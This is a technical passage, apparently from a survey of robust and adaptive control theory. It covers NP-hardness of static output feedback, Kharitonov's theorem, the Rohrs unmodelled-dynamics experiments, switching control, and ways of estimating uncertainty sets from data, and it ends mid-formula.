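ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of this proof. On 2 August 2026 the four researchers realised that the model could prove NP-hardness in one attempt, but the proof was long, hard to verify and based on techniques they didn't know. They worked with the model to simplify it, suggested other techniques, checked the arguments and replaced some with their own. The published version needs only basic matrix analysis and linear systems theory.

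Barkai and Shames (2026) had been working for about a year on the proof in *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*, which starts from the problem of choosing numbers with a given sum. Löfberg (2026) used ChatGPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in developing a proof that starts from the problem of ordering objects so that certain ones lie between others. All three proofs separate the frequencies of small building blocks.

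Even writing the answer down can be infeasible. Ahmadi and colleagues construct plants in which stability forces each gain in a chain to be at most roughly the square of the one before. With 172 states, the last gain must be positive but so small that writing it as a fraction takes more than a million binary digits. No real actuator could implement such a gain, but the problem is hard even without such extremes. In *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization*, Zhaobo Liu (2026) proves that it is NP-hard even for plants that, if they can be stabilised at all, have a solution with every gain equal to 1 or −1 and a fixed tolerance for errors. Liu also shows that the problem becomes tractable if the number of independent gains is fixed, even as the number of states grows. The hardness therefore matters much less for a controller with two or three gains than for one with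 many.

### Checking a whole box with four polynomials

A controller that works for every plant in a list may still fail for a plant in between. The polynomials

s³ + s² + s + 0.9 and s³ + 10s² + 10s + 99

are both stable, but their average, s³ + 5.5s² + 5.5s + 49.95, is not. For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c, the Routh–Hurwitz test requires a, b and c to be positive and ab to exceed c. The two products are 1 and 100, just above 0.9 and 99, while the average has a product of 30.25, well below 49.95.

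If the coefficients range over intervals, Kharitonov's theorem reduces the question to four polynomials. Starting from the constant term, they give the coefficients their lowest (L) or highest (H) values in the repeating patterns LLHH, HHLL, LHHL and HLLH. Take a in [2, 4], b in [3, 5] and c in [1, 5]:

| Pattern | Polynomial | ab | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLHH | s³ + 4s² + 3s + 1 | 12 | 1 |
| HHLL | s³ + 2s² + 5s + 5 | 10 | 5 |
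| LHHL | s³ + 4s² + 5s + 1 | 20 | 1 |
| HLLH | s³ + 2s² + 3s + 5 | 6 | 5 |

All four polynomials pass, so every cubic in the box is stable. The last polynomial is the worst case because it combines the smallest a and b with the largest c. It would fail if c could reach 7.

The proof uses the values of the polynomials at s = jω. For the cubic, the real part is c − aω² and the imaginary part is bω − ω³. These involve different coefficients, so at each frequency the family's values fill a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, with the values of the four special polynomials at its corners. A member could become unstable only if the rectangle touched zero at some frequency. The rectangle starts away from zero, so a side would have to reach zero first. But the value of a stable polynomial always turns anticlockwise around zero as ω increases. If zero lay on a horizontal side, the right-hand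 corner would be moving up and the left-hand corner down, so the side could not stay horizontal. The same reasoning rules out the vertical sides.

This argument depends on the coefficients varying independently. Suppose instead that one uncertain parameter q, between 0 and 3, appears in two of them:

s³ + (1 + q)s² + 3s + (1 + 2q)

Here ab − c is 2 + q, so every member of the family is stable. But the smallest box around the family has a in [1, 4] and c in [1, 7], and it contains the unstable polynomial s³ + s² + 3s + 7. Kharitonov's test covers the whole box, so it would reject a safe design because of a plant that cannot occur.

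Closed loops usually have such dependencies. Even if the plant's coefficients are independent, a controller with memory multiplies the plant's polynomials by its own, so one plant coefficient usually affects several closed-loop coefficients. When many uncertain real parameters enter this way, the shortcut no longer works, and computing μ exactly is NP-hard.

Löfberg's proof shows how much shared parameters can encode. For a constant N, his cubics have the form

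s³ + (N + u)s² + N(N + v)s + N²(N + u + v) + 1

and for them ab − c is Nuv − 1. He sets u = x₂ − x₁ and v = x₃ − x₂, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three of the gains. Stability then requires u and v to have the same sign, so x₂ has to lie between x₁ and x₃. A single such cubic is easy to satisfy. The difficulty comes from many cubics that share the same gains, since finding values that stabilise all of them means finding an order that satisfies every "between" condition at once.

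## The Rohrs experiments and a true system outside the set

Almost every controller described so far uses a fixed rule. In adaptive control, the main rival approach, the controller keeps adjusting its gains while the plant runs, so the designer can start knowing very little about the plant. By 1980 several groups had proved that adaptive controllers stabilise every plant in very large families. Soon afterwards, four engineers at MIT showed that a small neglected detail of the plant could make these controllers unstable.

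### Adapting towards a reference model

Suppose the plant is dy/dt = −a y + b u, and the designer knows only that b is positive. The designer chooses a reference model, which describes how the output should respond to a command r, for example

dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r

The controller is u = θr − ky. With a = 1 and b = 2, the gains θ = 1.5 and k = 1 would make the plant match the model exactly. The controller doesn't know these values, so it adjusts both gains according to the error e = y − y_M:

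dθ/dt = −γ e r

dk/dt = γ e y

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the output is positive and too high, for instance, k rises and the controller pushes back harder.

For γ = 1, the stability proof uses the function

V = e²/2 + (θ − 1.5)² + (k − 1)²

The error obeys de/dt = −3e + 2(θ − 1.5)r − 2(k − 1)y. When we differentiate V, the update laws cancel the last two terms and leave dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never increases, so the gains stay bounded, and e tends to zero for any bounded command. With suitable constants, the same proof works for every a and every positive b, a family that no fixed gain could cover.

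The proof assumes that there are no disturbances and that the plant really is first-order. For higher-order plants, the proofs of that time required the designer to know exactly how many more poles than zeros the plant had. The designer could then ensure that the part of the loop driving the error never lags by more than 90 degrees, a property called positive realness. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that models of physical systems are very inaccurate about phase at high frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) pointed out that small neglected time constants are enough to destroy the property.

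### A harmless-looking factor

In the example of Rohrs and colleagues, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), but it is really

P(s) = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor has two well-damped poles at −15 ± 2j and is almost exactly 1 for slow signals, so slow tests would not reveal it. Engineers call such behaviour unmodelled dynamics, which *Adaptive Control* defines as the case where the plant is not in the model set.

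With a fixed gain k, the closed loop has the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable for positive gains k as long as 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259, or k < 17.03. At that limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second, where the plant's phase lag reaches 180 degrees.

A fixed controller with k = 1 could therefore have its gain raised 17-fold before the loop became unstable. It also passes the small-gain test, which requires the peak of |WT| to be below 1. If the weight W equals the relative error that the neglected factor causes at each frequency, the peak is 0.21. A ball around the first-order model could thus have included the true plant with little loss of performance, whereas the adaptive controller's infinite family of plants does not include it.

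### What the simulations showed

Rohrs and colleagues started the adaptive controller at k = 0.65 and θ = 1.14, close to suitable values, with γ = 1. In some runs they added a disturbance d to the measured output.

| Command r | Disturbance d | Length of plotted run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
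| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | output appears to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | 1,120 s | output appears to settle, then unstable |

(They had presented a first version in 1982, in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Other researchers found errors in its simulations, which a 1983 report by Rohrs and colleagues corrected.)

At 16.1 radians per second, the closed loop responds in the opposite direction to the one assumed in the update law, so each correction increases the error. In the first run, the loop became unstable while the gains were still well inside the range where a fixed controller would be stable. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133 degrees and the adaptive loop stayed stable for 20 seconds, which is too short to rule out a slow drift.

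The second mechanism needs no special frequency, and the last run shows it most simply. With r = 0 the reference output is also zero, so the error is the measured output z itself, and the update law becomes

dk/dt = z²

The gain k can never fall. With a constant disturbance of 3, z settles near 3/(1 + 2k), so k keeps rising at the rate 9/(1 + 2k)² and passes 17 after about 800 seconds, when an oscillation starts to grow. Until then the loop seems to improve, since the error shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09. Halving the disturbance makes the drift four times slower but doesn't stop it, and neither does low-pass filtering.

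Rohrs and colleagues proved a more general version of this. The update law multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a constant part, whose integral grows without limit. The adaptation mechanism therefore has infinite gain, so a small-gain argument cannot guarantee that it tolerates any unmodelled dynamics at all.

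They also tried a less well-damped factor, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which lowers the limit on a fixed k from 17 to 4.4. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t then caused instability about as quickly as the disturbance five times larger had before.

### Åström's reply

The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 paper, however, accepted them where a backup controller or another "safety net" guarantees stability. Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. He thought the main problem was that the controller had to estimate two gains from data that could determine only one.

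With a constant command, the output eventually reaches the right value whenever θ = k + 0.5. Nothing in the data distinguishes one point on this line from another, so a small disturbance can push the gains along it. If the measurement contains a leftover oscillation of amplitude A, averaging the update laws shows that both gains rise at about A²/4 per second. For the disturbance 0.5 sin 8t, this predicts that k will reach 17 in roughly ten minutes, which matches the simulation.

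A command rich enough to determine all the gains is called persistently exciting. A step can determine one gain, and a sine wave can determine two. But the first run in the table failed even though its command, a constant plus a sine wave, was rich enough by the usual count. Åström therefore added that the excitation must be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency inputs. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps, but warned that the tolerance it provides may be extremely small.

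The designer often cannot choose the command. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding test signals or switching adaptation off, a principle he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Test signals disturb the plant, and a controller that has stopped adapting cannot follow changes in the plant.

### Repairing the update law

Other researchers changed the update law itself, and their work became known as robust adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) compares the drift to wind-up, in which an integrator keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove, and describes the changes as ways to stop the drift.

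One change is to add a dead zone, which stops the controller from adapting while the error is below a threshold. In the run with d = 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop k at 2.5. A threshold of 0.05 would be useless, because k would pass 17 before the error became that small. So the designer needs to know roughly how large the disturbances are. The controller also never corrects errors below the threshold.

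Another change adds a leak that pulls the gains towards zero. With dk/dt = z² − 0.1k, the gain in the same run again settles at 2.5. But the leak also acts when there is no disturbance. With a constant command of 2, it slowly pulls the gains along Åström's line to θ = 0.25 and k = −0.25, the point closest to zero. The loop then responds about six times more slowly than the reference model.

Projection keeps the gains within fixed bounds. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that with projection all signals stay bounded, whatever the command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. An earlier result, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, applied to plants whose full state the controller can measure. Bounded signals can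 still be large, and the designer must choose the gain bounds in advance. A cap of 10 on k is below the limit for the first plant of Rohrs and colleagues but more than twice the limit for the second. To choose a safe cap, the designer must know something about the neglected dynamics, which amounts to specifying an uncertainty set again.

### Switching between candidate models

A middle way is to keep an explicit set of plants and use incoming data to discard those that no longer fit. In multiple-model control, the designer prepares a finite list of models, each with its own controller. All the models run in parallel with the plant and predict its output. A supervisor switches to the controller whose model has predicted best, with a minimum waiting time between switches.

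According to *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026), classical theory proves that switching between candidate controllers eventually works but does not establish how long it takes. The difficulty is that a wrong controller may destabilise the plant during its trial, and the next trial has to start from the state it leaves. Sun and Jadbabaie estimate that state from the first few measurements of each trial and subtract its effect. With N candidates, their method finds the right controller in a number of steps that grows like N log²N, compared with N² for their earlier method.

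*Finite-Time Analysis of Supervisory Switching Control via Graph-Structured Model Evaluation* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) presents a later version that tests several models on the same data. The controller adds a small random signal to its input, and a model's prediction errors are correlated with that signal exactly when the model is wrong. When every trial can test every model, the time needed grows only as a power of log N.

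Both versions assume that the true plant is on the list and that the models differ by at least a minimum amount. The first commits to its most frequently chosen controller after a fixed number of trials, even if the true plant isn't on the list.

### Shrinking a continuous set

Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, extend the idea to continuous sets and nonlinear plants. Doyle is one of the co-authors. At each step, their controller does the following:

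1. Add the latest measurement to the data.
2. Choose a parameter that is consistent with all the data, moving no further from the previous choice than necessary.
3. Apply a robust controller designed for that parameter, which tolerates parameter errors of up to ρ.

In the example system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the disturbance w is between −1 and 1, and a is in [0, 3], the interval that was too wide for any static gain. The controller starts with the guess a = 1.5 and applies u = −1.5x. If x is 4 and the next state is 4.9, then a must lie between 2.475 and 2.975, and the consistent guess nearest to 1.5 is 2.475. After this one measurement, the interval is narrow enough for a fixed gain, because with u = −2.475x at most half of the state carries over to the next step, plus the disturbance.

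Ho and colleagues count a mistake whenever the plant violates its requirements at some step. Let M be the largest number of mistakes the robust controller can make when its parameter is always within ρ of the truth, and D the diameter of the set. Then the total number of mistakes, over an infinite time, is at most

M(2gD/ρ + 1)

where g, which is at least 1, measures how much the method of choosing parameters moves unnecessarily. Large moves use up a limited total distance, and between them the controller makes only a limited number of mistakes. This bound requires a method with a finite g, which is known to exist when the consistent parameters always form a convex set. Otherwise, the available bound can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

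The state also stays bounded, but the bound grows exponentially with D. In the scalar example, the long-run bound is about 32, but it would be about 35,000 for an interval of width 10. These are worst-case bounds. In 900 simulated tests of swinging up a pole on a cart, the method did only slightly worse than a controller that knew the true model. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) shows that no other strategy has a better worst case for scalar plants.

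### Planning for every model that remains

*Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020) uses the shrinking set to plan ahead. It assumes that the plant is linear with a known structure, that only certain parameters of its state matrix are unknown, and that the disturbances have known bounds. Instead of estimating a set once from a batch of data, the controller repeatedly computes a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. It then predicts an interval for each future state and chooses the actions with the best worst-case outcome. If the true parameters are in the region and the plan avoids collisions throughout these intervals, the real system also avoids collisions.

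The controller can also consider several structures at once. It rejects any structure that a new measurement rules out, and plans for the worst case among those that remain. Leurent and colleagues tested this on a simulated car at an intersection, where the other cars' routes were unknown, and on a simpler obstacle course with unknown friction. Each result comes from 100 runs.

| Task and controller | Collisions | Average return | Worst return |
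|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, best estimate | 4% | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Obstacles, robust | 0% | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| Intersection, best estimate with true routes given | 4% | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Intersection, best-fitting routes | 33% | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Intersection, robust | 0% | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The most telling comparison is between the last two rows, where committing to the best-fitting model caused a collision in a third of the runs and planning for all the remaining models caused none. The difference between 0% and 4% is less certain, because a controller with a true collision rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

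### When the true plant is outside the set

All these guarantees assume that the set contains the true plant. Leurent and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Sometimes the data show that the set is wrong, but the theory then no longer supplies a controller. If a is really 3.5 in the scalar example, the same first step with a disturbance of 0.5 leads to x = 8.5, which requires a to be at least 3.375, above every value in [0, 3].

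The error may also not show up in the data. The neglected factor in the Rohrs example hardly affects slow signals, and a loose bound on the disturbance can mask its remaining effect. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, adds that an identified model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. A model that fits well under a gentle controller may therefore be misleading under a more aggressive one.

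A guarantee over a set does not cover plants outside it, whether or not the controller adapts. The loop may still be stable with such a plant, as it is for the Rohrs plant with a fixed k of 1, or it may be unstable. Earlier, the controller u = −cy stabilised every plant k/(s − 2) with k between 0.1 and 10, as long as c was above 20. With c = 21 and the neglected factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229) in series, the loop is unstable for every k above 1.08, which is most of the range.

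With a fixed linear controller on a fixed linear plant, the loop is either stable or unstable from the start, and disturbances don't change which. An adaptive loop, however, can run well for ten minutes and then fail. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues therefore have the adaptive law propose a controller and a second algorithm decide whether to use it, based on how the plant behaved when that controller was last in the loop.

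## Estimating the uncertainty set from experimental data

In most of the cases so far, engineers chose the size of the uncertainty set by judgement, as with the 20% errors allowed in the distillation column's flows. A designer who can experiment on the plant can instead use the measurements to choose both the nominal model and the size of the uncertainty set around it.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, analysed this approach from the experiment to the final cost. Their method, Coarse-ID control, has four steps:

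1. Excite the unknown linear plant with random inputs and record its states.
2. Fit the matrices A and B by least squares.
3. Bound the errors in the fit.
4. Design one controller for every model within the bounds.

### From measurements to an error bound

The plant is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with n states, p inputs and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_w. In each of N runs, called rollouts, the experimenter starts the plant from zero and applies Gaussian inputs of standard deviation σ_u for T steps. Least squares then finds the estimates Â and B̂ that best predict each state from the previous state and input.

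The error is awkward to analyse because each state in a rollout depends on earlier noise. Dean and colleagues avoid this by proving their bound for an estimator that uses only the last step of each rollout. With probability at least 1 − δ,

size of (Â − A) ≤ (16σ_w/√λ) · √((n + 2p) log(36/δ)/N)

size of (B̂ − B) ≤ (16σ_w/σ_u) · √((n + 2p) log(36/δ)/N)

provided that N is at least 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/δ). The size of a matrix is again its largest singular value, and λ is the variance of the final state in the direction in which it varies least. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. For a given error, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to the number of states and inputs, which seems to be the best possible rate, since A and B contain n(n + p) unknown numbers and each final step supplies n equations. Plants that amplify their inputs in every direction are easier to identify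 because the noise matters less.

The constants in the formula are much too large for practical use. For the three-state plant described below, the formula gives an error bound of 1.1 for A after 1,000 rollouts of six steps, while the typical error is about 0.03. Dean and colleagues therefore also use a bootstrap. They simulate the whole experiment many times as if Â and B̂ were the true matrices, fit a new model each time, and take the 95th percentile of the errors as the bound. In their tests, this gave bounds about twice the true errors. For critical systems, where testing alone is not enough, they recommend the proven bounds.

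### Designing for all the models at once

The designer now has an estimate and two error bounds, ε_A and ε_B, and wants the controller with the lowest worst-case LQR cost. Finding this controller exactly is intractable in general. D–K iteration can search for a good controller, but Dean and colleagues knew of no result relating the loss of performance to the size of the errors.

They used system level synthesis, in which the designer chooses the closed loop's responses to a disturbance instead of choosing the controller directly. Let Φx(k) and Φu(k) be the matrices that give the state and input k steps after a disturbance. With a static gain K, Φx(k) is (A + BK)^(k−1), so the responses depend on K in a complicated way. But the responses to a disturbance on the estimated plant always satisfy the linear equations

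Φx(1) = I and Φx(k+1) = Â Φx(k) + B̂ Φu(k)

Conversely, any decaying responses that satisfy these equations come from some stabilising controller, usually one with memory. Searching over responses is therefore a convex problem.

On the true plant, the chosen responses violate the equations by an amount that depends on the errors in Â and B̂. By the small-gain test, the controller still stabilises the true plant if this mismatch has a peak gain below 1. Dean and colleagues bound this gain by a number γ that depends only on ε_A, ε_B and the responses. The square root of the average LQR cost on the true plant is then at most its value on the estimated plant divided by 1 − γ. They minimise this ratio by solving a convex problem for each of several values of γ.

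The interval a in [0.3, 1.8] shows what this simplification costs. Here â = 1.05, ε_A = 0.75 and the input gain is known. For a static gain k the test becomes

0.75/(1 − |1.05 + k|) < 1

which gives exactly the range found earlier, from −1.3 to −0.8. However, the bound on the average cost for k = −1.05 is 34, whereas the true worst case is 4.81. Memory doesn't help to pass the test either. Since Φx(1) = 1, the peak gain of Φx is at least 1 for every controller, so ε_A must be below 1 and the interval narrower than 2. Yet a controller with one remembered measurement stabilised all of [0, 3]. The test rejects it because it never uses the fact that the error is the same at every step. It therefore also covers plants that keep changing, which that controller could not handle. Dean and colleagues themselves suggest using this unused information to get a tighter design.

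For small errors they prove that

(J − J*)/J* ≤ 5(ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) M

where J* is the lowest value possible with full knowledge of the plant, ‖K*‖ is the size of the optimal gain, and M is the peak gain from disturbances to states in the optimal loop. The bound holds if the right-hand side is at most 1. With the statistical bounds inserted, the relative loss is proportional to √((n + p) log(1/δ)/N). Heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to identify, and unstable ones are the reverse, so the bound is most favourable somewhere in between.

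### The three-state experiment

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with three weakly linked states in a row. At each step, every state is multiplied by 1.01 and receives 0.01 times the value of each state next to it. Each state has its own input, so B = I, and the cost uses Q = 0.001 I and R = I. Noise and test inputs had variance 1, and each rollout lasted six steps. Without control, a disturbance in the least stable direction grows by 2.4% per step. They repeated the identification 100 times. After 60 rollouts, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of the 100 cases, and the user had no warning of failure in the rest.

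These failures occur because the cost function penalizes control effort so heavily that the optimal controller uses very little of it, and only reduces the growth factor from 1.024 to 0.961. If the fitted model underestimates this factor by more than 0.032, the resulting LQR leaves the true plant unstable, even if everything else in the model is exact. After 60 rollouts the standard error of the factor is about 0.023, so errors of this size are not rare.

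The robust design can tolerate much larger errors. A gain of about −A, which cancels the state in one step, passes the test whenever ε_A + 1.02ε_B is below 1. Typical errors after 60 rollouts are about 0.07 in A and 0.15 in B, so a solution exists even with bounds twice that size. But this gain has a control cost 22 times the optimum, and a lower cost is possible only if the error bounds are small enough. If the bounds are too large for any controller to pass, the program reports that it has no solution.

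In the simulations, certainty equivalence often had a lower cost than the robust controllers when it did stabilise the plant. Using bootstrap bounds instead of the true errors made the robust controllers modestly worse, and restricting them to static gains made them slightly worse. Performance improved by nearly a factor of ten when Dean and colleagues changed the objective by fixing γ at 0.999, so that they minimised the cost on the estimated plant and only had to keep the loop stable. Most of the loss therefore came from the loose bound on the cost, and much less from the stability requirement. They had no proof that this variant would do as well on other plants.

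The theorem is far too conservative to explain these results. With the proven error bounds at 95% confidence, it would apply to this plant only after about 48 million rollouts.

### Keeping every model that fits the data

A designer can also assume a hard limit on the noise and keep every model that could have produced the measurements. Take

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

and apply no input. If the state goes from 1 to 1.05, a must lie in [0.95, 1.15]. If it later goes from 2 to 2.16, then 2a lies between 2.06 and 2.26, which narrows the interval to [1.03, 1.13]. The second measurement is more informative because the same noise matters less when the state is larger. Any static gain between −2.03 and −0.13 now stabilises every remaining plant. Further measurements can only shrink the set, so a controller can also keep updating it while running, as some of the adaptive methods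 did.

With n states and p inputs, the set contains every pair (A, B) for which noise could explain the differences between x(t+1) and A x(t) + B u(t). Li, Shakouri and Camlibel note in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) that this set is bounded exactly when the recorded states and inputs together vary in all n + p directions. If the input gain in the example had also been unknown, an experiment with zero input would have provided no information about it.

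One controller can sometimes stabilise every plant in an unbounded uncertainty set. Suppose that x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) without noise, and that a single measurement with x = 1 and u = −1 gives a next state of 0.5. The data then determine only that a − b = 0.5, which leaves a and b unbounded. The gain k = −1 makes the closed loop x(t+1) = (a − b) x(t) = 0.5 x(t), so it stabilises every plant in the set. With k = −1.001, however, the loop is unstable for every b below −500 or above 1,500. Li and colleagues call a gain extremely fragile if, as here, an arbitrarily small change in it destabilises some plant in the set. They also show how to compute the gain that tolerates the largest change.

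### The matrix S-lemma

For larger plants, the designer needs a way to check infinitely many models at once. Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, found one for noise with a quadratic bound, such as a limit on its total energy. In the scalar example, two noise values of at most 0.1 have a total energy of at most 0.02, so the set consists of all a with

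g(a) = 0.02 − (1.05 − a)² − (2.16 − 2a)² ≥ 0

This is the interval [1.012, 1.136], somewhat wider than before. A gain k stabilises the whole set if f(a) = 1 − (a + k)² is positive wherever g(a) ≥ 0. For k = −1.074, write d = a − 1.074. Then f = 1 − d² and g = 0.0193 − 5d², so

f − g = 0.98 + 4d²

This is positive for every a, so f must be positive wherever g is at least zero.

In general one may have to subtract a multiple αg with α ≥ 0. The S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved, guarantees that a suitable α exists whenever one quadratic inequality implies another, as long as g is positive somewhere. Van Waarde and colleagues extended it to inequalities between matrices. For a plant with several states, they ask for a gain K and a positive definite matrix P such that

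P − (A + BK) P (A + BK)ᵀ

is positive definite for every (A, B) in the set. The matrix P defines a common Lyapunov function, a measure of the state's size that shrinks at every step for all the plants. Both the set and this condition are quadratic in A and B, so a single α can replace the infinitely many conditions. After the substitution L = KP, the remaining problem is convex, and its size does not depend on the length of the experiment. For a fighter-aircraft model with 750 measurements it had 56 variables, whereas earlier formulations would have needed at least 4,500.

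Van Waarde and colleagues call their method non-conservative, meaning that it finds a K and a common P whenever they exist for the given noise bound. The controller can still perform worse on the true plant than one designed for that plant alone, because it must also stabilise the others in the set. If the method finds no solution, a controller with memory, or a gain that needs a different P for each plant, might still stabilise the set. According to Li and colleagues, requiring a common P makes no difference for static gains when the data are free of noise. A common P also keeps the loop stable even if the plant jumps between members of the set.

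One of their examples shows how well a data-consistent set can preserve the links between errors. The true plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the noise energy over three steps is at most 1.

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

These measurements are compatible with values of a from −0.16 to 3.16 and b from 0 to 2. The energy bound can be rearranged into (a − 1.5b)² ≤ b − b²/2, whose right-hand side is at most 0.5, so the gain K = −1.5 keeps the closed-loop factor a − 1.5b between −0.71 and 0.71 for every plant in the set. Two earlier design methods found no controller from the same data. Separate bounds on a and b, like those in Coarse-ID control, would include the pair a = 3, b = 0, which no controller can stabilise.

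Van Waarde and colleagues also tested the method on an unstable plant with three states and two inputs. They generated 100 sets of 20 measurements at each noise level and recorded how often the method found a stabilising controller.

| Largest squared length of a noise sample | Success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 96% |
| 1.5 | 90% |
| 2.0 | 82% |
| 2.2 | 75% |
| 2.4 | 73% |

### The choice of noise bound

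The set depends on the assumed noise bound as well as on the data. In the aircraft example, the best possible squared performance measure with a known model was 1.000, where lower is better. The data-driven controller reached 1.007 with little noise and 3.579 with a hundred times as much. Lowering the assumed bound on noise energy by about 10%, to a value that still held, improved the second result to 2.706.

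More data does not necessarily make up for a loose energy bound. Suppose the designer allows an average squared noise of ε per step when the real average is σ². In the scalar case, the half-width of the set then approaches √((ε − σ²)/m) rather than zero as the experiment gets longer, where m is the average squared state. The least-squares error bound, by contrast, keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts.

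Bounding every noise sample separately avoids this problem but makes the design harder. In *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control*, Huang, Camlibel and van Waarde (2026) report that no tractable test is yet both necessary and sufficient when each sample has a bounded Euclidean length. One known sufficient test needs a separate multiplier for every measurement. Replacing the individual bounds with the quadratic bound of 2020 reduces this to one multiplier, but it lets the noise reach its full energy in every direction at once. For a system with n states, the total energy can then be up to n times what the original bounds permit. Huang and colleagues instead limit the total energy, which gives a smaller set except when there is only one state, where the two energy bounds coincide. They prove a new S-lemma for this set that again yields a necessary and sufficient test whose size doesn't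 grow with the data.

If each noise sample lies in a polytope, a region with flat sides, the set of models is also a polytope, and checking its corners is enough. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (Wang and Angeli, 2026) uses this to find a gain with a common P. It also covers noisy sensors, where an error v(t) in the measured state changes the apparent noise to v(t+1) − A v(t). Because this depends on the unknown A, the method first has to bound how much A can amplify the error. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2025) applies the idea to nonlinear plants built from known functions with unknown coefficients, but the computation needed to find the corners grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

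In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets*, Ning (2026) writes the design conditions directly in terms of the data instead of constructing the set of models, because methods based on such sets are limited by how tight the set is. This approach still requires known bounds on the noise.

### What each guarantee rests on

Conformal prediction is a third way to form a set, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, consider an engineer who has built and tested many designs, such as aerofoils of different shapes, and wants to control a new one. A program learns to predict A and B from the design's parameters. The engineer holds back some of the tested designs and measures the prediction error on each. With 99 designs held back, the 95th smallest error is the radius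 of a ball around the prediction for the new design.

The guarantee assumes that the new design is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that their order carries no information. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is within the radius with a probability of at least 95%. Successive states of one plant are not exchangeable, so a single long experiment cannot replace the collection of designs. The 95% is also an average over designs, and the risk may be higher for an unusual one. Patel and colleagues face a further complication because they know the tested designs' matrices only from estimates.

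Holding back data leaves less for training. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a procedure that starts from a small part of the data and repeatedly adds the cases the current design handles worst. The fewer cases it needs, the stronger the guarantee. The procedure still requires independent samples from one distribution.

| Set | Main assumptions | Guarantee that the true plant is inside |
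|---|---|---|
| Least-squares bounds | Linear plant, independent Gaussian noise | In 95% of repeated experiments |
| Data-consistent set | Correct form of model, noise within a known bound | Always |
| Conformal set | New plant exchangeable with the tested ones | For 95% of new plants |

The sets also behave differently when their assumptions fail. If the plant isn't linear, the least-squares bounds still shrink as data accumulate, so the designer becomes more confident in a wrong model. A data-consistent set may instead become empty. In the scalar example, this would happen after a further step from 1 to 1.30, which requires a to be at least 1.2.

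But a wrong noise bound can also go unnoticed. If the true value of a is 1 and the noise can reach 0.2, the same two measurements are possible, with noise of 0.05 and 0.16. The resulting interval, [1.03, 1.13], looks reasonable but excludes the true plant. Unmodelled dynamics are especially hard to cover with a fixed noise bound, because their effect grows with the signals.

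## Average case against worst case in learning a linear controller

An experiment gives the designer an estimate of the plant and a set of plants that probably contains the true one. Dean and colleagues designed the controller for the worst plant in that set. A designer could instead use only the estimate, or optimise average performance over the set, as engineers do when they train robots on randomised simulators. Fujinami and colleagues compared these three approaches on the LQR problem, using the same data for each.

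### Three objectives

Let θ stand for all the unknown entries of A and B, and let C(K, θ) be the long-run average cost of a static gain K on the plant θ. Least squares gives an estimate θ̂ after N experiments. The region is the ellipsoid G of all θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ N F̂ (θ − θ̂) ≤ 16 (d + log(2/δ))

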